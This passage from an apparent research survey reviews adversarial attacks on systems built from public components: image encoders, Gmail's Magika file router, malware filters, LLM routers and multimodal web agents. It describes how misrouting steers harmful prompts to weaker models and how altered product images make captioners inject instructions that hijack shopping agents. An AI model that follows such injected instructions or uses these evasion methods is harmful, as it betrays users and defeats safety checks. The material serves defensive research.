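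Xia and colleagues address this by adding random noise to the features at intermediate layers while computing the attack, so that it has to work for many possible values of H. They tested it on descendants of the Segment Anything Model (SAM), Meta's public model for outlining objects in pictures. One descendant outlines organs in CT scans. Its developers had adapted SAM's encoder and retrained the decoder that draws the outlines. The attacker had only the original SAM and could change each pixel by at most 10 brightness levels. A standard attack reduced the overlap between the model's outlines and the correct ones from 81.88% to 40.83%. With the added noise, the overlap fell to 6.34%. It fell to 5.22% when the attack also started from a perturbation tuned on 20,000 ordinary photographs.

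On a model derived from SAM that finds camouflaged animals, the standard attack did nearly as much damage as the new one. Pictures of such animals resemble SAM's training images, so the vendor's training probably changed the encoder's behaviour on them less.

The protection a system gets from further training depends on the kind of training. Full fine-tuning updates every weight. LoRA, which uses less computing power, freezes the original weights and trains small matrices alongside them. Pulfer and colleagues attacked three public encoders and gave the altered pictures to classifiers built on each version of the encoders. The table shows how often the classifiers still labelled the pictures correctly.

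| Public encoder | Encoder unchanged | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.2% | 10.4% | 92.4% |
| MAE | 6.2% | 15.6% | 87.3% |
| MSN | 9.9% | 14.0% | 84.5% |

On these figures, full fine-tuning is a good defence and LoRA is almost none. *Downstream Transfer Attack* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict the finding on full fine-tuning. Its attack minimises the average cosine similarity of the tokens at one or more layers inside the public encoder. It starts with the first layer and, if the similarity stays above 0.25, switches to the four deeper layers that are easiest to disrupt. Across ten datasets and three pretraining methods, the attack succeeded 93.11% of the time after full fine-tuning and 95.22% after LoRA.

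Part of the disagreement comes from what counts as a success. Zheng and colleagues count every classification error, including those the model would have made without an attack. Their rates also reach a natural ceiling, which is the error rate of random guessing. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, that ceiling is 90%, and their attack on a fine-tuned MAE encoder scored 89.92%, in effect destroying all the useful information in the pictures.

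The size of the alterations probably matters more. Zheng and colleagues allowed every pixel to change by 10 brightness levels. Pulfer and colleagues fixed the average quality of the altered picture, which works out to a root mean square change of about 2.5 levels. They also fine-tuned on ImageNet, a very large dataset that may have made the encoder differ more from its parent. Success rates varied widely even within Zheng and colleagues' tests. The attack succeeded 37.09% of the time against a DINO encoder that they had fine-tuned to read house numbers, compared with 78.00% after LoRA.

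The evidence on text is harder to interpret. In *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) found 29,148 chains on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in which developers had fine-tuned one text classifier from another, and tested ten of them. Weaknesses carried over from parent to child at an average rate of 78.57%, although the paper's introduction gives 71.3%. They compare the higher figure with a success rate of 58.24% on standard texts, which suggests that they selected texts on which the parent was vulnerable and then ran new attacks on the child. If so, the rate shows that parent and child are often vulnerable on the same texts, and an attacker with only the parent would probably succeed less often.

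Fine-tuning didn't generally make these text classifiers harder to attack. In the eight chains based on the BERT design, attacks succeeded more often on the child than on the parent, by an average of 16.84 percentage points. Attacks succeeded less often on the child in the two chains based on Electra, which is trained to detect replaced words.

### Choosing the wrong answer

An attacker can aim for a particular wrong answer without a copy of the head, even though the head decides what the features mean. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the target label with a second picture, the "threat image". If E is the encoder, F the unknown head and t the threat image, the attacker looks for an alteration δ to the input picture x that makes E(x + δ) equal to E(t). F then receives the same features for both pictures and gives the same answer, whatever its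 task. The attack on the cheque reader's encoder used the same idea, with a picture of the desired amount.

In practice, the features only come close to matching. Lei and colleagues trained a network to generate an alteration for each picture and tested it on ten small encoders and three datasets with ten classes each. On average, the head gave the threat image's label 60.83% to 100% of the time, depending on which dataset the attacker trained on and which one the system used. The attack still worked after the encoder was fine-tuned, with average rates between 84.26% and 100% for six encoders. The researchers attribute this to how little fine-tuning changed the encoders' weights.

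Cosine similarity, which worked best for VEAttack, was unreliable here and gave a success rate of 0% in several settings. It compares only the direction of the features. Changing the direction is enough for an attacker who only wants to move the features away from their original values, but an attacker who wants to imitate another picture also has to match the length of that picture's features.

These tests are fairly easy for the attacker because a ten-class head assigns a large region of the feature space to each label. A system that reads text or describes scenes makes much finer distinctions, so the features would have to match more closely. The attack also depends heavily on having the right encoder. The ten encoders had the same architecture and training pictures and differed only in training method, yet alterations made on one of them, SwAV, succeeded 93.30% of the time against one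 encoder and 3.61% against another.

### Changing the encoder on purpose

A vendor can use the same dependence for defence. It can start from an adversarially trained encoder such as FARE, but this lowers ordinary performance. In Mei and colleagues' tests, LLaVA's caption score without an attack was 102.4 with FARE and 115.5 with CLIP. Gen-AF, an earlier defence, applies adversarial training while the vendor adapts the encoder. It raised accuracy under attack from 35.58% to 62.28% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 81.99% to 68.69%.

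Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders*, report these Gen-AF figures and propose a way to avoid the trade-off. Their defence, ZePAD, takes two public encoders with different pretraining and gives both adversarial training. It adds a third encoder that the vendor trains on its own unaltered pictures. Each encoder has its own head, and ZePAD weights the three predictions by

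c = m × e^(3(m − 0.5)),

where m is the highest probability that the head assigns to any class. A head that is 90% confident therefore counts about six times as much as one that is 50% confident. The two hardened encoders tend to be more confident on altered pictures, and the private one on ordinary pictures.

The attacker in the main tests used the original public encoder and a budget of 10/255. The table gives averages over eleven kinds of encoder.

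| Task | Ordinary accuracy, undefended | With ZePAD | Accuracy under attack, undefended | With ZePAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.34% | 93.57% | 22.41% | 78.27% |
| STL10 | 82.63% | 82.51% | 52.03% | 73.13% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 66.41% | 94.59% | 13.11% | 86.97% |

The large gain in ordinary accuracy on house numbers probably comes from the private encoder, which was trained on house numbers, while the public one was trained only on CIFAR-10. The defence also worked, though less well, when it was trained once on CIFAR-10 and used for other tasks, with 59.47% accuracy under attack on house numbers.

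Some of the protection comes from having encoders the attacker didn't copy. In one test on animal photographs, accuracy under attack was 35.46% without the defence, 59.40% with three encoders but no adversarial training, and 74.71% with the full method. An attacker who knew about ZePAD could download both public parents and attack them together, and adversarial training doesn't guarantee that their weaknesses differ. In Mei and colleagues' tests, attacks built using TeCoA greatly damaged the system that used FARE.

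The attack in these tests, AdvEncoder, also adds one fixed pattern to every picture instead of computing a new alteration for each. Zheng and colleagues show that a defence against fixed patterns can fail against alterations computed for each picture. After they trained a classifier on pictures altered with a fixed pattern, it classified 97.89% of pictures correctly under that attack but only 26.25% under theirs. When they trained it on their own alterations, accuracy was at least 87% against both attacks, but accuracy on ordinary pictures dropped from 97.69% to 90.5%.

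### Public encoders as proxies for closed models

The makers of closed vision-language models don't usually disclose their encoders, so an attacker who uses CLIP as a proxy relies on transfer between different encoders. Judging by open models, exact matches between proxy and target seem to be getting rarer. According to *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), LLaVA and OpenFlamingo use the same version of CLIP, but the newer Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Kimi-VL each have their own encoder.

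*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) uses altered pictures to make shopping agents ignore price limits. In a preliminary test on different encoders, its attack succeeded 82% of the time against CLIP, 52% against the related EVA-CLIP, 45% against SigLIP and 39% against InternViT.

Untargeted attacks on closed models often work. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) describes attacks that use ALBEF, a public vision-language model, as the proxy and aim to make captions match the picture less well. They succeeded 67.71% of the time on Claude 3.5 and 67.46% on GPT-4o. Without a correction for biases specific to the proxy, the rates were 52.71% and 58.70%. Newer models may be harder to fool. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) also used ALBEF, and altered both a picture and its text to change a model's judgement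 of whether they match. It found the small GPT-5 models more robust than the small GPT-4.1 models.

In a targeted attack, the attacker alters a picture so that the closed model describes a different one, chosen by the attacker. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) describes a common test. The attacker computes the alteration on three public CLIP encoders at once, with 300 steps and a budget of 16/255. The closed model then captions both the altered picture and the target picture, GPT-4o rates the similarity of the two captions, and a rating above 0.5 counts as a success. *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the same three encoders and the same threshold against models including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 mini. A caption can probably pass this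 test by getting the general scene right, which is much easier than making a cheque reader output exactly 100.00.

By October 2026, targeted attacks of this kind had worked at least sometimes on stronger closed models. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports successes against all twelve models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. For each model, the original and target pictures were slightly more alike in successful attacks than in failed ones.

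Using several proxies helps here, as it did in Liu and colleagues' attacks on image classifiers. In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, attacks computed on one open vision-language model succeeded against GPT-4o 13% of the time, and attacks computed on another succeeded 16% of the time. Attacks computed on both models together succeeded 41% of the time, and adding two more proxies raised the rate only to 45%.

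## What happens when the known component routes or filters inputs?

An attack on an image encoder reaches the final answer through the distorted features that the encoder passes on. A router passes on only the original input, and its output decides which of several models will process it:

y = s_k(x), where k = r(x).

The router chooses which model handles each input, so an attacker who fools it can keep an input away from the model best able to catch the attack.

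Suppose a mail service uses a router to send each attachment to one of two scanners. One catches 99% of malicious PDFs, and the other, built for Windows programs, catches 5% of them. If an attacker can make the router send 90% of malicious PDFs to the Windows scanner, the share that gets through is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 86%. Without the attack, it would be 1%. Improving the PDF scanner so that it catches 99.9% would lower the 86% by only about 0.1 percentage points.

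A filter runs before components that are slower or need more compute, and can end the analysis early. Its effect on security depends on which decisions it can make alone. If it can only reject inputs, an attacker has to get past it and every later component, so adding it to an otherwise unchanged system never makes an attack easier. If it can also accept inputs, the attacker succeeds at least as often as the filter wrongly accepts, however good the later components are.

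### Gmail's file-type router

Gmail scans attachments in stages because running every advanced malware detector on every file would be too slow and expensive. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues describe a fast signature check followed by file-type classifiers, which route each file to a specialised scanner. One of these classifiers is Magika, which recognised 113 file types at the time of the study. According to Google, Magika's accuracy lets it send 11% more files to the specialised scanners for malicious documents, so it improves security as long as nobody attacks it. Its developers had said that they did not design it to resist attacks.

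Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end. Google had published Magika's weights. The researchers, who worked at Google and Google DeepMind, sent several test files through Gmail with Google's permission and found that the deployed model behaved like the public one. The two had the same weights at the time, so anyone could download an exact copy of the router.

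The attack used gradients to find influential bytes, tried replacements for them and kept the one that misled Magika most. The first test used ten files of each type and did not require the files to still work afterwards. Changing five bytes fooled Magika on 90% of them. The second test covered seven common formats, including PDF, ZIP and Word documents, and changed only bytes that don't affect how a file opens or runs. Changing 13 bytes then fooled Magika in 90% of cases, and with more changes the attack succeeded on every file.

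Thirteen bytes are less than 1% of what Magika reads, but the number of bytes changed is a poor measure of how much work an attacker has to do. Keeping changes faint matters for pictures because a person may look at them. Nobody inspects the bytes of an attachment, so an attacker can change thousands of them as long as the file still works. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge this and use the count mainly to show how fragile the model is and to compare defences.

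### One file through the whole system

The 90% success rate measures only how often Magika named the wrong file type. Most of the study's experiments test just this step. To see whether a misrouted file could get through Gmail, Nasr and colleagues ran a single proof of concept with a malicious PDF, which Gmail delivered to a second account they controlled.

The file also had to pass antivirus checks and mislead conventional file-type tools. The researchers chose a PDF that popular antivirus products did not detect, so signatures were unlikely to stop it. Gmail's rules for file extensions can block a file or send it straight to a particular scanner, regardless of what Magika would have decided, so the researchers sent the test file without its usual extension. Recipients are less likely to open a file like this, although the test file still opened as a PDF on Ubuntu.

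The test showed that the complete attack was possible against a widely used service. Nasr and colleagues did not measure how often the wrong scanner misses a misrouted file or how often a file passes the other checks, so the test doesn't give a success rate for the whole system. They confirmed that the files used in the proof of concept remained malicious, but did not check this for every format.

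### From an exact copy to an imperfect proxy

A company that publishes a model can deploy a different version of it, leaving attackers with an imperfect proxy. Nasr and colleagues tried several ways of doing this, assuming that the attacker knows the training method and can collect similar data but doesn't have the deployed weights.

The simplest change is to retrain the same design from different random starting weights. Attacks transferred from one such model to another succeeded 35% of the time with ten changed bytes, whereas the white-box attack had reached 90% with five. But an attacker can also retrain the model, and attacks computed on several of these proxies at once nearly matched the white-box attack. Even one extra proxy helped noticeably.

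Using a different architecture for the deployed model made transfer from a single proxy even harder. The researchers then gave the attacker a collection of proxies, each at least 95% accurate, that varied in the number and size of their layers. This raised the success rate again, but it couldn't guarantee that the attacker would evade a defender with plenty of computing power.

Hiding which bytes the deployed model reads also protected it against an attacker with one proxy model. But training up to 4,096 proxies, each reading a different random selection of bytes, raised the attack's success rate above 90%. An attacker could use fewer proxies by first sending probe files to narrow down which byte positions the model reads, much as Sitawarin and colleagues identified a hidden crop.

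Adversarial training of the private model against changes of up to ten bytes reduced its accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, and training against changes of up to 15 bytes reduced it to below 90%. A drop of two percentage points matters for a service that sorts billions of attachments. Attackers could still defeat the trained model by changing more bytes.

The researchers also tried to make the public model a bad proxy for the private one. They trained it to stay accurate while its gradients pointed in different directions from the private model's, which lowers the cosine in the 1/cos θ rule. This defense worked against an attacker who used only the public model, but an attacker who used the same training to make more proxies recovered much of the lost success.

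### The defence that Gmail deployed

In all these cases, the attacker could train enough proxies to cover the likely differences. The defence Gmail adopted creates far too many possible versions for this to work. Before the private model reads a file's 1,536 bytes, the system divides them into 16-byte blocks and scrambles each block with one round of AES, a standard encryption method, using a secret key. The model learns to recognise file types from the scrambled bytes.

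Full AES repeats the scrambling for at least ten rounds, after which two nearly identical files look unrelated and a classifier has no pattern to learn. In a standard single round, changing one byte alters only four of the 16 bytes in its block, so some of the file's structure remains. Accuracy fell sharply when the researchers added rounds. One round would be much too weak to protect a message, but here the attacker never sees the scrambled bytes. It takes less than a microsecond per file.

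Nasr and colleagues tested this defence against an attacker who trained 512 proxies, each with its own key. Changing 50 bytes fooled the deployed model only 20% of the time, and some of those errors may not be due to transfer, because large numbers of random changes also cause some errors.

The defence does not cover an attacker who obtains the key or who can search with a very large number of queries. The researchers claim only that the public version of Magika no longer gives attackers an advantage. The system still depends on its router, so if someone finds another way to make it misdirect a file, the right scanner still won't receive that file.

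### Filtering malware to save time

OBELISK, a malware detector by Ponte and colleagues, has a filter that can accept files as well as reject them. The detector's first level holds 236 malware signatures and a list of known harmless Windows files. If a file matches neither, the static model estimates the probability that it is malicious. The third level runs the file in an emulator and passes a report to the behaviour model.

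Emulation takes about 8.1 seconds per file, while extracting the features for the static model takes about a quarter of a second. In the standard version of OBELISK, every file that the first two levels don't flag goes to the emulator. That includes nearly all harmless programs, so the system needs at least four seconds per file on average. To save time, Ponte and colleagues added early exits controlled by a number δ:

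- if p ≤ δ, the system accepts the file as harmless;
- if p ≥ 1 − δ, it rejects the file as malware;
- otherwise, the third level decides.

They tested twelve values of δ, from 0.0001 to about 0.037. The choice of δ greatly changes the attacker's task, although even at the largest value the system accepts a file without emulation only if the static model assigns it at least a 96% probability of being harmless. The static model adds up the outputs of many decision trees and converts the total, ln(p/(1 − p)), into p, the probability that the file is malicious. A malicious file with p = 0.98 has a total of 3.9. The attacker has to lower this to −9.2 if δ is 0.0001, but only to −3.3, a little over half as far, if δ is 0.037.

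The early exits also let the researchers train on less data. In some versions, the static model learned only from files the signatures had left undecided. In others, the behaviour model also learned only from files the static model was unsure about. These choices gave three families of twelve systems each, for a total of 37 configurations including the standard version.

Without an attacker, early exits appeared to shorten training while keeping detection accurate. The version that trained fastest used the largest δ and trained the behaviour model on 3,373 reports, compared with 67,611 for the standard version. It still caught about 96% of malware and raised false alarms on about 1% of harmless files.

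### What the attacker knows about the filter

Ponte and colleagues attacked all 37 configurations with altered versions of 700 malicious files. Their attackers had either the static model itself or a public substitute for it, with or without knowledge of the signatures. The attacks transferred to the full system more often when the attacker knew more. The table shows the approximate share of attacks that the signature level stopped in the standard version.

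| Attacker's copy of the static model | Signatures secret | Signatures known |
|---|---|---|
| Public substitute | 75% | 25% |
| Exact copy | 75% | 25% |

At this level, having the exact static model made no visible difference. An attacker who copied the most accurate component but didn't know about the signatures in front of it lost about three-quarters of their attacks before that component processed them. Under the strong reading of Collado and Stangl's hypothesis, the exact copy should have been enough.

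Many of those attacks probably failed because the alterations looked suspicious. The signatures correctly identified about 13% of the unaltered test files, and slightly less than half of the test files were malware, so they recognised roughly 28% of unaltered malware. By contrast, they stopped 75% of the attacks. When attackers knew the signatures and avoided triggering them, the share of attacks stopped fell to 25%, close to the rate for unaltered malware.

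Two earlier studies found the same effect. In one, *Demystifying the Role of Rule-based Detection in AI Systems*, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) attacked static models by adding material from harmless programs to malware. Adding more material generally helped the attacker against the models alone. When signatures screened files first, detection sometimes rose as the attack got larger, because fragments of one harmless program triggered a rule that the complete program did not. According to the paper, an attacker could not easily have predicted this by checking the harmless programs.

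### How early exits weaken the system

The standard version of OBELISK, which has no early exit for harmless files, was the most robust against almost every attacker and tied for most robust against the one who had the exact static model but not the signatures. The versions trained on the least data were the least robust. With the largest δ, many attacks beat the whole system by beating only the static level, because a low enough score there ended the analysis.

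The versions with early exits were most robust when δ was around 0.003 to 0.005, near the middle of the tested range. Smaller values were probably less robust because δ also controls rejection. When δ is 0.0001, the system rejects a file immediately only if the static model gives it a malware score of at least 99.99%. A file with a score of 99% goes to the behaviour model, which is less accurate and can clear malware that the static model scored correctly.

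The standard version runs the behaviour model on more files, but the model's weakness also limits the benefit. Ponte and colleagues found that, even after training on all the data, the model stopped few attacks that had passed the first two levels. After training on only 3,373 reports, it stopped almost none. In the fastest version, early exits therefore let files skip the last level and left that level with too little training data to catch the attacks that did reach it.

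The attacks also slowed the system down, because the added material made feature extraction slower and because altered files that passed the static level without reaching an early exit went to the emulator. An attacker could perhaps use this to overload the detector, but Ponte and colleagues leave that question to future work.

Their results probably understate what a determined attacker could do. They made each attack against the early levels and then tested it on the complete system. Optimising attacks against the system's final output would have meant waiting for the emulator at every step, which was too slow for 37 configurations. They also left out attacks on the behaviour model, for which they found no stable public tools. Their malware dates from 2022, and they excluded files that the emulator could not process, although a real product has to give some verdict on those files.

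### When a filter protects and when it opens a shortcut

In both Gmail and OBELISK, an early decision can keep a file from reaching a later component. Misrouting can greatly weaken Gmail's detection, because a scanner built for PDFs should be much better at catching malicious PDFs than one built for another format. In OBELISK, a file can skip the behaviour model, which is the less reliable of the two learned models, so the shortcut does less harm than the pipeline diagram suggests. It would do more harm if the behaviour model were better.

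*SLIFER* (Ponte, Trizna and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar pipeline in which any level could reject a file but none could accept one early. The attack directly targeted one of the pipeline's static models, starting with 1,000 malicious files that the model detected, and 388 of them evaded it. The full pipeline still caught 86% of the 388, so only about 54 files got through. The attack therefore succeeded with 39% of files against the component but only about 5% against the full pipeline, even though the attacker had an exact copy of the component. The pipeline caught 71% of the 388 without its signatures and 76% without its behaviour model.

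This attacker did not adapt to the signatures, and judging by OBELISK, one who did would have been more successful. The two pipelines also used different static models and signature collections, so the comparison between them is rough. But the result is consistent with using a filter that can only reject files, because the attacker had to find files that passed every level, and many alterations that fooled one level did not fool another.

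Even SLIFER accepted some files unintentionally, because it treated a file as harmless when no level raised an alarm and the emulator crashed. If it had treated such files as malicious, it would have detected 93% of the altered files instead of 86%. About half of the successful attacks therefore depended on this error-handling rule rather than on fooling the behaviour model. Treating crashes as malicious would have been hard to use in practice, because on the same collection of files it raised the false alarm rate for harmless programs from 6.4% to 26%.

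Accepting files early can be safe. OBELISK also accepts a file without further analysis if the file's hash, a short code computed from its entire contents, exactly matches one on a list of harmless Windows files. With a secure hash function, an attacker can't feasibly build a malicious program with the same hash as a Windows file. A learned model gives no such guarantee, because its decision to accept depends on features that an attacker can gradually change.

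When a filter can only reject files, a later model cannot overrule its false alarms. In the 2025 study, signatures raised false alarms on about 1% of harmless files. For OBELISK, the researchers discarded every signature that caused a false alarm in training, which left few false alarms but also fewer signatures to catch malware.

### Routers between language models

Some chatbot services save money by using a router, which estimates how difficult a question is and sends it to either a cheap, weak model or an expensive, strong one. In *Rerouting LLM Routers*, Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025) attacked four public routers by adding a short string of tokens to each question to get it sent to the strong model.

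Public routers range from good to nearly useless as proxies for private ones. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, attackers with an exact copy of the router redirected 96% to 100% of the questions that would have gone to the weak model. Attackers who used a different router as a proxy redirected 11% to 96%, depending on the pair of routers. Among commercial routers, the attacks redirected 79% to 91% of such questions on Unify, but only 15% to 21% on NotDiamond in the main test.

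These attackers get better answers or increase someone else's bill, which rose by a factor of about 1.7 on Unify, and they don't avoid the strongest model. Shafran and colleagues left open whether misrouting could also help an attacker evade safeguards.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RerouteGuard*, tested that possibility with 250 harmful prompts. The strong model, GPT-4o, gave harmful answers to 10.4% of them, and the weak one, Mixtral-8x7B, to 76%. Without an attack, each router sent about half of the prompts to each model. The attacker could see the router's scores and tried to send everything to the weak model. If a fraction w goes there, and the altered prompts are otherwise as effective as the originals, the expected share of harmful answers is

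10.4% + w × 65.6%.

The table compares this formula with the measured results.

| Type of router | Sent to weak model under attack | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after | Predicted by formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 96.2% | 42.8% | 73.4% | 73.5% |
| Similarity to past questions | 72.6% | 45.2% | 58.9% | 58.0% |
| BERT classifier | 61.4% | 45.2% | 52.4% | 50.7% |
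| Fine-tuned language model | 47.8% | 40.4% | 39.5% | 41.8% |

The formula is accurate to within about two percentage points, so the choice of model explains nearly all of the effect. The formula also implies that misrouting would gain this attacker nothing if the weak model refused harmful requests as reliably as the strong one, so a service could limit the damage without improving its router. Both models are now old, and the gap between the models in a current service may be much smaller.

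The attack on the fine-tuned language model slightly reduced the share of prompts that reached the weak model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that adding unusual text to a question makes it look more complex, so the router is more likely to send it to the strong model. This would explain why attackers generally find it easier to raise costs than to avoid scrutiny.

An attacker may not need to fool the router. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025) found that several routers already sent most prompts from a standard set of harmful requests to the weaker model, which made attacks on the system more successful. Routers are trained to judge how difficult a prompt is, not how dangerous, so they can classify a short harmful request as easy.

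*Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) recommends routing on information that the application controls, such as the task type or a list of topics that must always go to a particular model. It warns that users could otherwise tell the router to treat a question as easy. Shafran and colleagues found that such plain instructions worked poorly on the routers they tested, at least for reaching the strong model, but that their optimised strings worked well. Routing on information the application controls would protect against both. Gmail can't apply this remedy as easily, because the sender of an attachment controls its name, extension and entire contents.

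## How does the risk change in agents built from several models?

An agent built from several models keeps returning to the same web page, whereas a router processes an input once to pick a path. More than one of the agent's models may also process the same picture, so a seller who alters one product photo gets several chances to mislead the agent.

Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, describe such an agent as a graph. Each node is a component, and each arrow carries the output of one component to the next. They study four kinds of component:

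- A captioner turns each picture on the page into a line of text.
- A policy model reads the user's request, the screenshot and any captions, and chooses the next action.
- An evaluator reads the record of a finished attempt and judges whether it did what the user asked. If not, it writes a short critique and the policy model tries again.
- A value function scores several possible actions, and the agent takes one with a high score.

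The simplest agent has only a policy model. In agents with more models, an altered picture can enter through the captioner, the screenshot that the policy model reads, and whatever the evaluator or value function reads. The evaluator's critique also creates a loop, because it goes back to a component that has already run.

### How much influence can each arrow carry?

The Agent Robustness Evaluation framework, which Wu and colleagues introduce, gives each arrow, or edge, a weight. Suppose an edge carries an output c, such as a caption. AdvIn(c) is the highest attack success rate that c could cause if the attacker interfered with nothing further downstream. The weight of edge e is the average of this over all the outputs the edge carries during an attack:

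λ(e) = E[AdvIn(c)].

In a predictable environment, AdvIn(c) is 1 if a policy model that perfectly followed the caption c would do what the attacker wants, and 0 otherwise.

In Wu and colleagues' example, 80% of captions contain instructions to pursue the attacker's goal, and the policy model follows half of those instructions. The edge from the captioner to the policy model has a weight of 0.8, because a policy model that followed all of them would pursue the attacker's goal 80% of the time. The edge leaving the policy model has a weight of 0.4, because this policy model pursues the goal only 40% of the time. The drop from 0.8 to 0.4 measures how much the policy model protects the agent.

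An edge's weight depends only on the components upstream of it, so a developer who replaces the policy model doesn't have to measure the captioner again. An edge counts as 0 in any run where the agent doesn't use it, so if the evaluator accepts 40% of first attempts, no edge in the second attempt can weigh more than 0.6.

In a simple chain, each of these weights is the product of the conditional probabilities for survival and correction up to that point. But an evaluator that reads the page has its own edge from the outside world, so the weight can rise again after falling. A low weight in the middle of the graph limits the damage only if no altered input enters later.

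### One altered picture on a web page

Wu and colleagues tested this on VisualWebArena, a test environment with a classifieds site, a forum and a shop. They wrote 200 tasks, each with a user's request and a conflicting goal for the attacker, such as getting the agent to put a certain item in the cart or to report the wrong colour. The attacker is an ordinary seller or poster who can change one picture, about 5% of the screenshot, by up to 16/256 per pixel. A script checks whether the attacker succeeded. Every run started on the page with the altered picture, so the success rates don't account for the chance that the agent never visits that page.

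The policy model was closed, but the usual captioner had open weights, so the attacker had an exact copy of only the captioner. The attacker used gradient steps on that copy to produce pictures that made the captioner write a chosen text, often a complete instruction, such as an instruction to tell the user that the product was no longer available. The table gives the results for agents that used GPT-4o as the policy model.

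| What the attacker changes | Proxy | Captions with the attacker's message | Attacker's goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture, with an open-weight captioner | Exact copy of the captioner | 92% | 31% |
| Picture, with GPT-4o writing the captions | Four public CLIP encoders | 38% | 19% |
| Picture, with no captions | Four public CLIP encoders | – | 10% |
| Text of the listing | None | – | 40% |

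An attacker can do more harm with a copy of an agent's captioner than with a copy of its image encoder. Someone who distorts an encoder's features has to guess how an unknown language model will respond to them, but a captioner writes sentences, which any language model can read. By altering an image to change its caption, the attacker gains almost as much control as they would by editing the page's text. Developers add captioners because they make agents better at ordinary tasks, but adding one also creates this weakness.

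With GPT-4o as the policy model, component success was 92% but end-to-end success was only 31%, far from what the strong reading of Collado and Stangl's hypothesis predicts. With the older GPT-4V and the same captioner, end-to-end success was 67%, about twice as high. Wu and colleagues' best guess is that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to give untrusted content less weight than the user's instructions.

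When there was no open component to copy, the attack altered the picture to push its CLIP features towards a short description such as "a red chair" and away from a description of its actual content. Computing the alteration on a version only 180 pixels across worked better than using a larger one, probably because fewer pixels leave less room to fit quirks of the CLIP encoders used as proxies. In a separate test on GPT-4V, alterations computed with all four encoders together produced the desired caption for 71% of pictures, compared with 9% to 31% for those computed with a single encoder.

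The drop from 19% to 10% without captions occurs because a captioner receives the picture alone, while in a screenshot the picture is small and has truthful text around it. In a simulation, the attack succeeded 55% of the time with a 256-pixel picture in a 512-pixel screenshot and no other text. It succeeded 13% of the time with a 128-pixel picture in a 2,048-pixel screenshot and text describing the original picture. Agents on phones, where pictures fill more of the screen, may be easier to attack.

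### Adding a component that checks the agent's work

An evaluator catches some of these errors if the attacker can't reach it. Wu and colleagues simulated this by giving each component either a truthful caption or one from the attacked captioner.

| Added component | Without it | Reads truthful captions | Reads attacked captions | Only this component attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | 31% | 25% | 36% | 8% |
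| Value function | 31% | 26% | 38% | 8% |

With truthful captions, the evaluator accepted first attempts that served the attacker in 18% of tasks, compared with 31% before. Second attempts added 7 points, for a total of 25%. With attacked captions, the evaluator accepted such first attempts in 21% of tasks. It also rejected some good attempts and, in 6% of tasks, wrote a critique that pointed towards the attacker's goal. Second attempts then added 15 points, bringing the total to 36%, so they accounted for most of the increase.

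The value function failed in a similar way. The agent in this test considered several actions at each step, including ones the policy model rated less likely. When only the value function received the attacked caption, it sometimes gave one of those actions the highest score, so considering more actions at each step gives the attacker more of them to promote.

The differences between the columns are small for a test of this size. With 200 tasks, the 95% confidence interval around 31% runs from about 25% to 38%, which covers nearly all the figures for agents whose policy model was attacked. Wu and colleagues compared the agents on the same tasks, which makes the comparison more reliable, and both components moved the result in the same directions. The 8% figures are harder to attribute to chance. They also seem more important, because in those runs the policy model received only truthful captions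 and the agent would have been safe without the extra component.

Keeping altered inputs from the evaluator is difficult in practice, because it has to see what the agent saw, including the altered picture, to judge what the agent did.

### Comparing captions with pictures

Wu and colleagues also tried a check aimed at the captioner. The agent sends each picture on the page separately to GPT-4o for a new caption and replaces the old caption if the two differ. This reduced the captioner attack's success to nearly zero. The check is expensive because each picture needs its own request, and 70% of the pages had more than ten pictures.

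The attacker in that test had fooled only the open captioner. An attacker who knew about the check could target GPT-4o's captions through the CLIP encoders. That attack had corrupted 38% of GPT-4o's captions, so Wu and colleagues reuse this edge weight as the upper bound on success. The agent that relied on GPT-4o's captions followed the attacker in only 19% of tasks, which is probably a better estimate of the actual success rate. The 38% bound also applies only to this attack and doesn't account for what the policy model picks up directly from the screenshot.

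Other defences did little. Having GPT-4o paraphrase the untrusted text lowered the attack's success rate from 31% to 27.5%, presumably because a reworded instruction keeps its meaning. Telling the policy model to trust pictures over captions and to ignore embedded instructions did not help.

### From the model's answer to the browser's click

GPT-4V, GPT-4o and the agents built on them are now outdated, and later work has adopted a stricter test of success. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, counted an attack as successful only if the browser clicked on the attacker's item. By this measure, their adaptation of Wu and colleagues' attack succeeded 8.9% to 15.6% of the time. They used different models and goals, so this result doesn't overturn the 31%, but it does reveal a step that the earlier attack didn't address.

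Many web agents number the items on a page. The model answers with a number, and ordinary code extracts it and clicks the matching item. If the attacker's product is item 3 when they prepare the picture but item 7 when the user visits, an attack that makes the model answer "3" promotes someone else's product.

Han and colleagues' own attack, WebMirage, assumes that the attacker has the model's weights and the agent's code. It works as follows:

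1. Find the positions on the page where the attacker's item could appear.
2. Build many versions of the page, with the item in different positions and among different competitors, and work out its number in each.
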